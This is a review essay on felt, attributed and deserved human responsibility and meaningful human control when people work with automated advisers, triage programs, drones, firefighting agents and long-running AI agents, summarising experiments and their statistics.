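*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor reports when one of 30 milk tanks is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. If the operator flushes it, the factory loses 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to look inside takes 15 minutes, which costs 750 shekels if the tank is empty.

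Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that their memory of whether a tank was empty was right 90% of the time. Even when an operator thinks there is still milk in the tank despite an alert, the chance he is right is only about 0.2%. Flushing then has an expected cost of less than 12 shekels, compared with almost 750 for going to look. A rational operator always flushes, so his choices add nothing to the sensor's and his share is zero. Four of the five employees the researchers asked nonetheless held the operator responsible when a full tank was lost.

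The zero is an average, and some alerts deserve more suspicion than others. With these costs, checking the tank is worthwhile whenever the chance that it contains milk exceeds about 13%. In the example that the employees judged, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour before the alert, and a full tank lasts about four hours. The supervisor was out of the control room at the time. An operator who knew when the tank had been filled would have had a strong reason to check, however reliable alerts usually were. Douer and Meyer designed their measure to compare system designs over many future decisions, so it can't show who was at fault for one past decision.

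An operator with a share of zero can still be responsible for following his policy of trusting the sensor, because that policy responds to reasons. If false alerts became common, a sensible operator would start checking the tanks. When the sensor fails without warning, the operator needs no excuse for lacking control, because he made the right decision with the information he had.

### Theoretical, measured and subjective responsibility

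*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that compared real people with the model's rational ones. Students played quality inspectors. On each trial, a participant saw a rectangle and decided whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed a program's verdict. Everyone completed 100 trials with each of two programs, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

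In the first experiment, with 60 students, the weaker program classified 69% of items correctly and the stronger one 87%. The researchers varied how much the lengths overlapped so that, working alone, half the students could do about as well as the weaker program and half about as well as the stronger one.

In the second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two programs that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One program was set to balance the two kinds of error as the participants should have, while the other was set so strongly against missing defects that it also flagged 65% of the intact items. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, later repeated the harder task with 30 pairs of students. In each pair, one student did the task and the other watched.

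The theoretical share in the table is what the formula gives for a perfectly rational person. The measured share comes from the participants' choices. The last column shows how the participants who did the task rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participant's task | Program | Theoretical share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Harder | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
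| First | Harder | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First | Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| First | Easier | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second | Harder | Stronger | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second | Harder | Stronger, overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |
| Pairs | Harder | Weaker | 69% | 81% | 4.5 |
| Pairs | Harder | Stronger | 12% | 49% | 2.5 |

People relied on the programs roughly as the model predicts, with one large exception. In all three experiments, participants with the harder task should have left nearly everything to the stronger program, but their measured share of causal responsibility was three or four times the ideal. They overestimated their own ability, and their extra share consisted partly of mistakes. In the first experiment, they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the program.

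Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the theoretical and measured shares in the first two experiments. The correlation is based on only six group averages, and it doesn't measure how far apart the two shares were. In one group, people's measured share was 34 percentage points above the theoretical one. The model is therefore better at predicting which arrangement will give people a larger share than how large that share will be.

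The ratings also followed the measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94 across the same six averages. Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution quite accurately. The ratings did rise and fall with the actual share, but a 2.5 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. They add that the two measures became identical after normalisation in the second experiment, but that experiment compared only two programs, and the usual ways of normalising would make any two pairs of averages identical if they were in the same order. Further analysis suggested that participants based their ratings more on how good the program seemed than on how much they had contributed.

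These ratings came from statements about using and relying on the program, such as "I could have similar performance without it", and none mentioned blame or duty. Participants also rated their agreement with a separate statement that a person aided by the program "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, those with the harder task and the stronger program rated their own contribution at 2.5, but their agreement with this statement averaged 4.3. The wording differs too much for an exact comparison, but these participants apparently saw little conflict between contributing very little to a decision and remaining responsible for it.

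## When do people feel responsible for a system's actions, and when are they blamed?

In the quality inspection experiments, the worst mistake a participant could make was to misjudge a rectangle. Felt responsibility, or how responsible people consider themselves to be, may work differently when someone gets hurt. Psychologists have studied it by paying participants to give each other electric shocks and by having military cadets decide on simulated drone attacks.

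### Giving and following orders

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), participants could earn money by pressing a key that took money from another participant or gave them a painful shock. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter told them which key to press. A tone followed each key press. In the second experiment, participants estimated the delay before the tone at 367 ms when they chose freely and 426 ms when they followed orders (d = 0.63, a medium effect). Longer estimates again mean weaker intentional binding. Participants also felt less responsible when they followed orders.

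Perhaps the person who gives an order gains what the person who follows it loses. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested this in *Only giving orders?* with 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided whether to give the victim a shock and earned five cents for each one, while the commander watched. In the other, the commander told the agent whether to give the shock, and both earned the money. The commander and the agent each estimated the delay between the agent's key press and the tone.

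| Role | Who decided | Estimated delay | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent | Commander | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander | Commander | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander | Agent | 475 ms | Not reported |

Orders weakened the agents' binding (d = 0.73) and reduced their felt responsibility even more (d = 1.37). Commanders gave almost the same estimates whether they decided or only watched. Caspar and colleagues conclude that when one person orders another to act, neither has much sense of agency over the result. Yet the commanders said they felt highly responsible, and the researchers suspect they reported what they thought they ought to feel.

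Commanders in this experiment only spoke, so they may have lacked the bodily signals that come with pressing a key. In a second experiment, with data from 31 women, the commander pressed a key that displayed an order on the agent's screen and then estimated the delay between her own key press and the tone. Commanders felt 90% responsible when the agent had to obey. This fell to 64% when a computer displayed a random order whatever the commander had chosen, and to 42% when the agent was free to disobey. Binding did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

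These ratings don't match actual control, because commanders felt more responsible when they had no influence than when they had some. When the computer displayed random orders, commanders knew their choice made no difference to the victim. When agents were free to disobey, they did so about 32% of the time. If commanders gave both orders equally often, an order to give a shock made one 36 percentage points more likely. One possible reason for the ratings is that commanders could hold an agent who was able to refuse responsible, but not a computer that picked at random. Money may also have mattered, because commanders earned nothing from the shocks when agents could disobey.

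Weaker binding didn't consistently lead participants to give more shocks. They gave slightly more as commanders than as free agents in the first experiment, but fewer in the second.

The later paper *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which participants gave orders to a person, gave orders to a simple robot that pressed buttons, or passed on the experimenter's orders to a person. In the first study, about 40 participants felt 82% responsible when they commanded the robot, 81% when they commanded the person and 56% when they only passed on orders. In the second, the ratings from 48 participants were 86%, 76% and 56%. The difference between robot and person in that study was moderate (d = 0.47). The 28 people in it who gave usable estimates showed no difference in binding. Because the first study found almost no difference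 between robot and person, the extra responsibility for the robot's actions may not be a reliable finding.

People evidently don't feel less responsible just because a machine carries out their order. But this robot could only do as it was told. A triage program that chooses between patients may be more like the agent who was free to disobey.

### Drone operators and their advisers

Many systems advise people instead of carrying out their orders. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. A grid showed the positions of allied soldiers and sometimes an enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby, with a probability between 10% and 50% depending on their distance. For example, with 20 allies at a risk of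 10%, an attack would kill two allies on average, so it was better than waiting. At a risk of 40%, it would kill eight on average.

The researchers varied what they called the system's autonomy. At the lowest level, the display only marked the area around the enemy. At the next level, it also showed the risk to allies on a coloured scale. At the highest, it recommended for or against an attack, based on which choice would lead to fewer allied deaths on average. After each block of 45 trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

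The cadets' average ratings fell from 84 to 72 to 59 as the level of assistance rose. This was a large effect, with the level of assistance accounting for 36% of the variation left after removing stable differences between cadets (partial eta squared = 0.36). Binding did not change significantly.

The cadets had the same power throughout, because the system never attacked by itself and they had to confirm every choice. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94.1% of decisions without the risk scale or the recommendation, and in 95.8% with the recommendation, which was not a significant difference. Two thirds of the trials were easy, so the change in the difficult third may have been closer to five percentage points. Felt responsibility fell by 25 points even though the cadets mostly did what they would have done anyway.

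Binding was weaker in the dilemmas than in the easy trials (partial eta squared 0.21). The researchers had expected the opposite because an earlier study had found a stronger sense of agency in moral situations. Binding could have been weaker because the dilemmas were harder to decide, since the cadets took about twice as long over a dilemma as over an easy decision to attack.

Assistance had a smaller effect in the group's follow-up. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 cadets and officers, who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide on an attack that could also harm civilians. On the same scale, they rated their responsibility at 69 with AI advice and 75 without it (partial eta squared 0.25). Time pressure lowered the rating from 73 to 71. These participants gave a rating after every decision,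 right after seeing its outcome. Participants in the earlier study gave one rating for each level of assistance, which may have drawn more attention to the differences between the levels.

The quality of the advice may matter too. In a related experiment, *Split-Second Decisions*, some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants felt less responsible when they had AI support, but the paper reports that they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake. Even so, AI support made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations.

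Cadets may not be typical. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) found that junior cadets had a reduced sense of agency even when they chose freely. According to *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets also had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even if they did so to spare someone pain.

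### Does a weaker sense of agency cause weaker felt responsibility?

Binding and felt responsibility both fall when people follow orders. People may feel less responsible because they feel less like agents, and there is some evidence from the brain that the two are related. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues found that greater activity in the medial frontal gyrus went with a stronger sense of agency under coercion, and found a similar association with responsibility ratings. But something else, such as how actively a person plans the key press, could affect both agency and responsibility and so produce these associations.

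Other results suggest that felt responsibility and binding are only loosely connected. Commanders' felt responsibility fell from 90% to 42% without a significant change in binding. The cadets' felt responsibility also fell when they received advice, again without a significant change in binding. Conversely, in the first experiment on command, people who chose and gave shocks themselves showed stronger binding than people who ordered shocks, but did not feel significantly more responsible.

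All of these comparisons rely on binding, which is a doubtful measure of agency. The only other measure of agency in the first battlefield study was the responsibility rating itself, so that study can't show whether agency and responsibility affect each other.

A better test would change the feeling of agency without changing who decides, what they know or what happens. Nakashima and Kumada's irrelevant flash, which made people feel they had more control over a moving circle, might do this. If cadets who saw such a flash whenever they pressed the attack key felt more responsible for the attacks than cadets who did not, that would be good evidence that the feeling of agency affects felt responsibility.

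Without such a test, the simplest explanation is that people mostly infer their responsibility from what they know about the situation, such as who made the choice and whether anyone could refuse. They could do this without feeling anything in particular when they pressed the key.

### Can the sense of agency show meaningful human control?

In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, supervised by Giulio Mecacci, Tiebosch (2024) argues that people's sense of agency is closely connected to meaningful human control. If the two rose and fell together, engineers could use people's sense of agency to test their designs.

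Tiebosch starts from the tracking condition, which a system can meet even when it overrides a person's immediate intention, if doing so serves the person's more general aims. Tiebosch then cites experiments in which the sense of agency follows a similar pattern. In one, described by Pagliari and colleagues, participants played a game in which they moved a dot that responded with a delay. They felt more agency when a computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. They had less direct control over the dot, but it did more of what they wanted. Tiebosch concludes that the sense of agency depends heavily on whether a system shares a person's intentions, and that this gives tracking an empirical foundation.

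This is a reasonable explanation of why help can increase felt control, but a much weaker way to check for meaningful human control, because the feeling can be mistaken. Pagliari and colleagues note that illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems. People can also underestimate their control. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) reports that people tend to feel less agency when an AI system seems more like an agent, even if their objective control hasn't changed. A hospital could then lower physicians' ratings of their own control just by giving the triage program a name and a voice.

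Even an accurate feeling isn't enough to establish tracking, because the relevant reasons may belong to patients or lawmakers, whereas in the dot game only the player's goal mattered. The feeling isn't evidence of tracing either, because a player can enjoy the computer's help without knowing how it works.

The sense of agency is still worth recording. If physicians suddenly report less of it after a software update, the hospital has a reason to check whether the program still follows their instructions. The hospital has to check this by examining the program's behaviour.

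### Blame when the partner is a machine

People who work with a machine may also have to answer to others. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't show which member had caused it. One member was always human, and the other was an AI system for some participants and a second human for the rest. Participants either imagined being the first human or judged that person from outside, and rated the person's responsibility from 0 to 100.

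| Study and mistake | Person judged | With AI partner | With human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: irresponsible lending | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2: filing error | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4: discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
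| 4: discrimination | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. This is surprising because earlier research had found that people readily blame algorithms for errors. Nyilasy and colleagues think that teamwork makes people consider how free each member was to act. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human, and this statistically accounted for the difference, whereas how much of a mind they thought it had did not. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy instead of changing it, so they can't rule out that people first blamed the human and then described the AI as less free.

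Nyilasy and colleagues also write that the effect is strong enough to counteract the self-serving bias, people's tendency to avoid blame. The fourth study suggests that the effect and the bias are additive. Participants gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than they gave someone else when the partner was an AI, and 9.8 points less when the partner was human. They took on more responsibility with an AI than with a human, but were about as lenient towards themselves in both cases.

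These results need not contradict the battlefield studies, in which AI advice made people feel less responsible. Those studies compared cadets' responses with and without advice, while the bank studies compared an AI partner with a human one. People may feel most responsible when they act alone, less with a machine and least with another person. The slightly higher ratings for commanding a robot than for commanding a person would fit this order.

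The bank studies are limited because the researchers did not preregister them, all four used the same kind of workplace, and nobody had really harmed anyone. People may behave differently when they have something to gain. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Some people therefore seem to use the AI to make a selfish choice easier, even if people on average hold the human more responsible.

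### A fatal triage error

Unlike the bank studies, the two experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* varied how much control the human had. In total, 780 participants read about a triage system, Astra, that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. They rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

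The first experiment, with 260 people, varied how much control the nurse had over Astra. In the loop, Astra's decisions needed the nurse's approval. On the loop, the nurse intervened only when necessary. Out of the loop, the nurse had no control once the system was running. Ratings of the nurse hardly differed between in the loop and on the loop, but being out of the loop made a very large difference (d above 1.39). With an effect of that size, the average rating in one group lies beyond about 92% of the ratings in the other. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed considerably (d above 0.73), but ratings of Astra stayed the same.

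Lawmakers and scholars often treat the distinction between being in the loop and on the loop as important. These participants didn't, and they may have been right. A nurse who can stop a decision but lets it stand influences the result in much the same way as one who approves it, provided that both have enough time and information. Douer and Meyer's model also assigns both the same share of causal responsibility if time pressure plays no role.

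The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants assigned more responsibility to the IT staff and the board, but their ratings of the nurse and Astra did not detectably change. The shift was small by the usual standards (partial eta squared of 0.021 for the IT staff and 0.034 for the board, or d values of roughly 0.3 and 0.4), although the study describes it as pronounced.

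Participants may have been fair to the nurse. They rated each party separately, so they could hold the board more responsible without holding the nurse less responsible. If the design was at fault but the nurse had a fair chance to notice the error, the nurse might well be just as responsible. The nurse's responsibility should fall if the fault also kept the nurse from understanding what Astra was doing.

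### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

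One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light on the control panel showed whether the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. Many accounts attribute the accident to human error. Eva's screen had the same defect as the control panel.

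The experiments on blame support part of Elish's idea. People assign more responsibility to a human whose partner is a machine, and faults in the system's design don't relieve the nurse of responsibility. But participants clearly distinguished a nurse who was out of the loop from one who could intervene, so they don't simply blame whoever is nearest. The danger of unfair blame is greatest when an operator has control officially but not in practice. For example, a hospital could move a nurse from out of the loop to on the loop by giving them a stop button and two seconds to press it. If outsiders look only at the nurse's official role, they will blame the nurse far more than before, even though the nurse has hardly any more control.

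The triage experiments didn't test whether outsiders would overlook how little time the nurse had to react. To find out, researchers could tell all participants that the nurse was on the loop, but tell half that the nurse had two seconds to react and the other half two minutes. If both groups blamed the nurse equally, this would be strong evidence of a moral crumple zone.

Elish also considers companies, courts and news media, which vignettes can't represent. A company that sells a triage program knows more about the program's faults than the nurse does and has a financial reason to call an accident human error.

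### Felt, attributed and deserved responsibility

Hanna, a nurse in a hypothetical hospital, supervises a triage program at night. She has ten seconds to stop each of its decisions. After a software update, her screen shows each patient's oxygen level on arrival instead of the current one, but the label hasn't changed and nobody has told her. A man's oxygen level drops while he waits. The program uses the arrival reading and sends him home. Hanna sees nothing wrong, so she doesn't stop the decision, and he dies.

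The battlefield studies suggest that Hanna probably felt less responsible for this decision during the shift than if she had made it without a program, although the deaths in those studies were simulated. She may feel terribly guilty when she hears about the man, but neither feeling shows whether she was at fault.

Other people will probably hold Hanna about as responsible as if she had approved the decision herself, because she was on the loop. They may also hold her more responsible than if her partner had been a human colleague. When they learn about the faulty update, they will blame the IT staff and the board more, but they may not blame her any less.

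She deserves little or no blame. She could have stopped the decision, but she had no reason to think the reading was out of date. The people who changed the display without telling her are more at fault, as are any managers who knew that ten seconds was too short for a proper check.

Now suppose a colleague had warned Hanna about the old readings a week earlier, and she had meant to report the problem but never did. During the shift she might feel the same as before, and people who hadn't heard about the warning would judge her the same way. But she would deserve some of the blame, because she knew enough to prevent the death and had a week to do it.

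## Can one division of work secure all three kinds of control?

Hanna had ten seconds for each decision and a screen that showed old readings. The hospital can fix the screen by correcting a label. The ten seconds come from the team design, which sets which decisions the human makes, which the program makes, and when. The hospital could instead require her to approve every decision, let the program only advise her, divide the patients between her and the program, or have her instruct the program before the shift. Van den Bosch and colleagues think the best design depends on the task, the workload and the values at stake.

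### Approving everything

If nothing happens until Hanna approves it, she can stop every breach of the guidelines and every decision that conflicts with her own values. In principle, this gives her full normative and moral control, but she needs time to check each decision. Suppose a careful check takes five minutes and a patient arrives every four. In an eight-hour shift, 120 patients arrive and she can check 96. The other 24 have to wait, or she has to check everyone less carefully.

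People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, face the same problem. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. After enough requests for permission, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, an effect called approval fatigue. People also agree with a system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. The hospital could ask Hanna to enter her decision first, but this takes even more time, so it would be realistic only for a sample of patients.

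Her subjective control could be high or low. She has the final say on everything, but people in the aircraft task felt less agency when they only engaged a manoeuvre that the computer had chosen.

### Taking advice

In November 2020, three months before the main triage experiment, van der Waa and colleagues had seven health professionals try an earlier version of the simulation. Four had done triage as volunteers and three worked in a hospital. They triaged 16 patients alone, then 16 with advice from a program, then 16 that they divided with a program. In the last round, a program triaged 16 patients by itself, based on answers the professionals had given to a questionnaire. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

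Five of the seven ranked advice first. They felt in control and responsible for the patients, and thought their decisions complied with both the guidelines and their own values. But many of these professionals changed their minds when the program disagreed with them. They took its advice to represent what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had in fact based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts, whose task was easier because they didn't have to consider how many beds were free.

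Psychologists call this uncritical acceptance of a machine's suggestions "automation bias". The program's advice came with explanations, partly to prevent this bias, but the professionals felt too rushed to read much. One ignored the explanations because he thought the program's advice reflected other doctors' views. Explanations can't correct excessive trust if that trust keeps people from reading them.

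The advice can also be biased. In the experiment for *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a Radboud University thesis, participants triaged pandemic patients with either a biased or an unbiased adviser. Neither adviser gave explanations. Participants with the biased adviser didn't resist its bias or correct for it in the team's results.

Advice is therefore good for subjective control. It may also help people follow the guidelines, since compliance in the later TNO experiment was higher with advice than without. The danger to moral control is harder to notice, because a physician can always refuse a biased adviser's advice but has no reason to do so while every decision still feels like her own.

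### Dividing the patients

If the program handles the easy patients, the physician has more time for those whose cases raise moral questions. The professionals liked the speed, and one deliberately left patients with the program so that they would get care sooner. But most found it hard to keep an overview. Whenever the program sent someone to intensive care, their own patients had one bed fewer, so they felt they had to watch the program's patients too. Watching them used up much of the time the division was supposed to save.

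The program may also mistake a hard case for an easy one. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, consider a robot that keeps routine decisions and hands morally sensitive ones to a human, who can take over any decision at any time. If the robot keeps a decision that is really sensitive, they count it as a hit when the human takes it over and a miss when the human leaves it with the robot. If the decision is routine, taking it over is a false alarm and leaving it is a correct rejection. False alarms waste time, but a miss lets the robot make a moral decision that a human should have made.

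In their 2025 experiment, Verhagen and colleagues measured how often people miss such decisions. They first asked 54 people to rate how morally sensitive various firefighting situations were, and fitted a formula to the ratings for each type of decision. One such decision is whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. If the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source of the fire, the formula is

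sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building collapses

on a scale from 0 to 6. The result is 3.47 with 60 minutes left, 4.47 with 40 and 5.47 with 20. The experiment used two agents that differed only in their threshold. The less autonomous one handed over decisions that scored above 3.5, and the more autonomous one handed over those above 5. With 40 minutes left, only the less autonomous agent would ask the human. With 60 minutes left, neither would, although sending people into an overheated building hardly seems routine.

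On average, the people who rated the situations became uncomfortable with a machine deciding once sensitivity reached about 4.2, so the researchers treated this as the right threshold. In the experiment, 72 participants worked with each agent in turn to rescue victims from a simulated burning office building. Participants could take over any decision from the agent or hand it back.

The researchers measured participants' felt control, knowledge of the situation, understanding of the agent, correct interventions and understanding of their moral responsibility. A participant's score for meaningful human control was the lowest of these five scores, so someone who intervened perfectly but answered only 40% of the questions about the agent correctly could score at most 40%.

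| | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the agent gave to the human | 71% | 19% |
| Average score for meaningful human control | 51% | 47% |
| How often felt control determined the score | 26% | 12% |
| How often interventions determined the score | 1% | 19% |

With the less autonomous agent, participants had more to do, and subjective control was more often their weakest point. This is probably because the statements that measured it were partly about workload, as in the triage experiment. With the more autonomous agent, the problem was more often that participants didn't intervene. They took over only 27% of the decisions with a sensitivity of 4.2 or more that the agent kept.

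The difference in the overall score was statistically significant but small, and partly built into the measure, because an agent that hands over every decision above 3.5 leaves none above 4.2 for the human to miss.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. Participants did have more moral trust in the less autonomous agent and overrode it less often. But only 38 of the 72 noticed any difference between the agents, although one gave them almost four times as large a share of the decisions. Of those who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. If people were equally likely to prefer either agent, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur about 8% of the time. It seems more important that nearly half the participants didn't notice such a large change in how much they decided, because they could hardly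 report it in a questionnaire about subjective control.

The agents also explained their allocations in one of three ways. One group of participants saw only the basic information, including the predicted sensitivity. A second group also saw how much each feature of the situation contributed to that prediction, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options. The third group took over more decisions than the other two. With the more autonomous agent, only this group took over increasingly often as sensitivity rose above 4.1.

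Participants took on more decisions when the agent explained consequences, and the researchers infer that people take on more moral responsibility when given such explanations. But the effect was small, and the type of explanation did not significantly affect the score for meaningful human control. Still, explaining what is at stake seems more likely to prevent misses than explaining the agent's arithmetic. The researchers wrote the consequences themselves before the experiment, whereas an agent at a real fire would have to foresee them.

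*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a more practical system for firefighting robots. The robot proposes and explains its next destination and drives there by itself, so that firefighters don't have to steer it by camera through smoke.

### Instructing in advance

The health professionals all found the last round uncomfortable. They could only watch as the program triaged the patients according to the answers the professionals had given in the questionnaire. One didn't feel part of a team without a role in the decisions. Some noticed that the program followed the values they had stated, but none of them felt that stating those values had given them control. They also felt less responsible than in the other rounds.

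They may have been right to feel they had little control. As in the later experiment, patients got one to three points for their symptoms, but here 2.5 points were enough for intensive care and 1.5 for the ward. Professionals could state up to four preferences, about age, profession, gender and children, and each added or subtracted 0.25 points. With a single preference, severely ill patients scored at least 2.75, moderately ill patients between 1.75 and 2.25, and mildly ill patients at most 1.25. So a single preference couldn't change the level of care anyone qualified for, and could at most determine who got the last bed.

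This round also always came last, after the professionals had got used to making decisions themselves, which may have made it feel worse. The study provides valuable accounts of their experience, but with seven participants and a fixed order, it can't show how large the differences between designs are.

Instructions can give a person much more control than this questionnaire did, depending on how much they leave open. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three weapons. A guided torpedo only carries out the decision of the people who fired it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship has more freedom. A vessel with orders to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat has the most. In triage, "give the last bed to whoever has waited longest" is like the torpedo, while "give it to whoever needs it most" is like the vessel. The first instruction gives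 the physician firm control but may have terrible results in a case she didn't foresee, whereas the second covers every case but leaves much of the moral decision to the program.

*How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023) compared detailed instructions, broad goals and an intermediate form in a simulated kitchen. Each had different strengths and weaknesses.

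Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible and staying able to adjust them when the situation is clearer. Hanna could do both if the program woke her for anything unusual. This seems better than any of the four designs alone, because she can think about her values without time pressure and still step in. But it doesn't guarantee all three kinds of control, because the program might fail to recognise an unusual case.

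Checking a random sample of the patients the program handled alone would help with that. If it should have woken Hanna for 5% of them, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. She could then correct her instructions for the next night, but this would not help the patients already affected.

### When fewer options are safer

A person's freedom to decide is sometimes dangerous. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. They had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A support system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some people with all six and others with four, two or one. In the first nine situations, it never greyed out the correct action.

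People with only one option made better and faster decisions. When the drone crashed, they also felt less responsible and had a weaker sense of having caused the crash. The other three groups did not differ significantly in felt responsibility or accuracy. Faas and colleagues find it promising that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in this experiment, removing options brought no detectable gain in safety until only one was left.

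The difference in felt responsibility may also have another cause. In the tenth situation, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. For people with a single option, this was usually their only crash. Many of those with more than one option had also crashed the drone earlier by choosing badly. Everyone rated their responsibility at the end, so these people may have been remembering their earlier mistakes.

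People with one option could still reject it, but they rarely did, and rejecting it wouldn't have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which make oversight look real without letting the overseer prevent anything. An overseer with only a pseudo-choice could easily become a moral crumple zone.

Whether safety and control conflict depends on how good the overseer's interventions are. Suppose a triage program is wrong about 5 of 100 patients. A physician who may overrule it corrects three of these errors but wrongly overrules it for six other patients, so the team makes eight errors instead of five. The hospital has a good reason to restrict her, but whoever restricts her should answer for the five errors she can no longer correct. If training reduced her wrong interventions from six to one, the team would make three errors, and letting her overrule the program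 would be safer than restricting her.

### Agents that work for hours

Software developers now often give an AI agent a long task and look at the result later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that they combine several forms of control. They restrict the agent before giving it any task, revise its plan with it, steer it while it works and review the result.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that even good instructions can't fully specify an agent's steps in advance, because the agent chooses and revises them as it works. Updates, new tools and stored memories can also change how the same agent behaves from one task to the next, so a physician can't be sure that instructions that worked well last week will work tonight.

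Watching the agent constantly isn't a good solution either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely can defeat the purpose of using one. The study also finds that seeing an agent's reasoning helps users only if they can keep up with it and understand it.

People may also believe they are supervising an agent well when they aren't. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI coding agents, and looked separately at how well they thought they were doing, what they did, and whether it worked. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the specific evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Confidence in one's checks can mislead people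 in the same way that Eva's subjective control misled her, although confidence and subjective control aren't quite the same.

Felt control can also change when the agent's actions stay the same. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research suggesting that people perceive more control when they start the delegation themselves than when the system does. A physician might therefore feel more in control if she hands over the night's patients herself than if the program offers to take them, even if it makes the same decisions either way.

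A good plan and continued involvement from the user seem to help. In an earlier study, 248 people used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected both trust and the team's performance. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) adds that trust fell easily when a plan only looked plausible.

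Better displays may help too, but the evidence is still thin. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for watching and steering many long-running agents. Its small user study supports the value of seeing what agents are doing, but the paper leaves experiments with live human steering to future work.

None of these results isolates the effect of the delay between instruction and outcome. Researchers could isolate it by giving people the same program and instructions, then showing some of them the results after a minute and others after eight hours. They could then check both groups' judgements of agency against the program's log.
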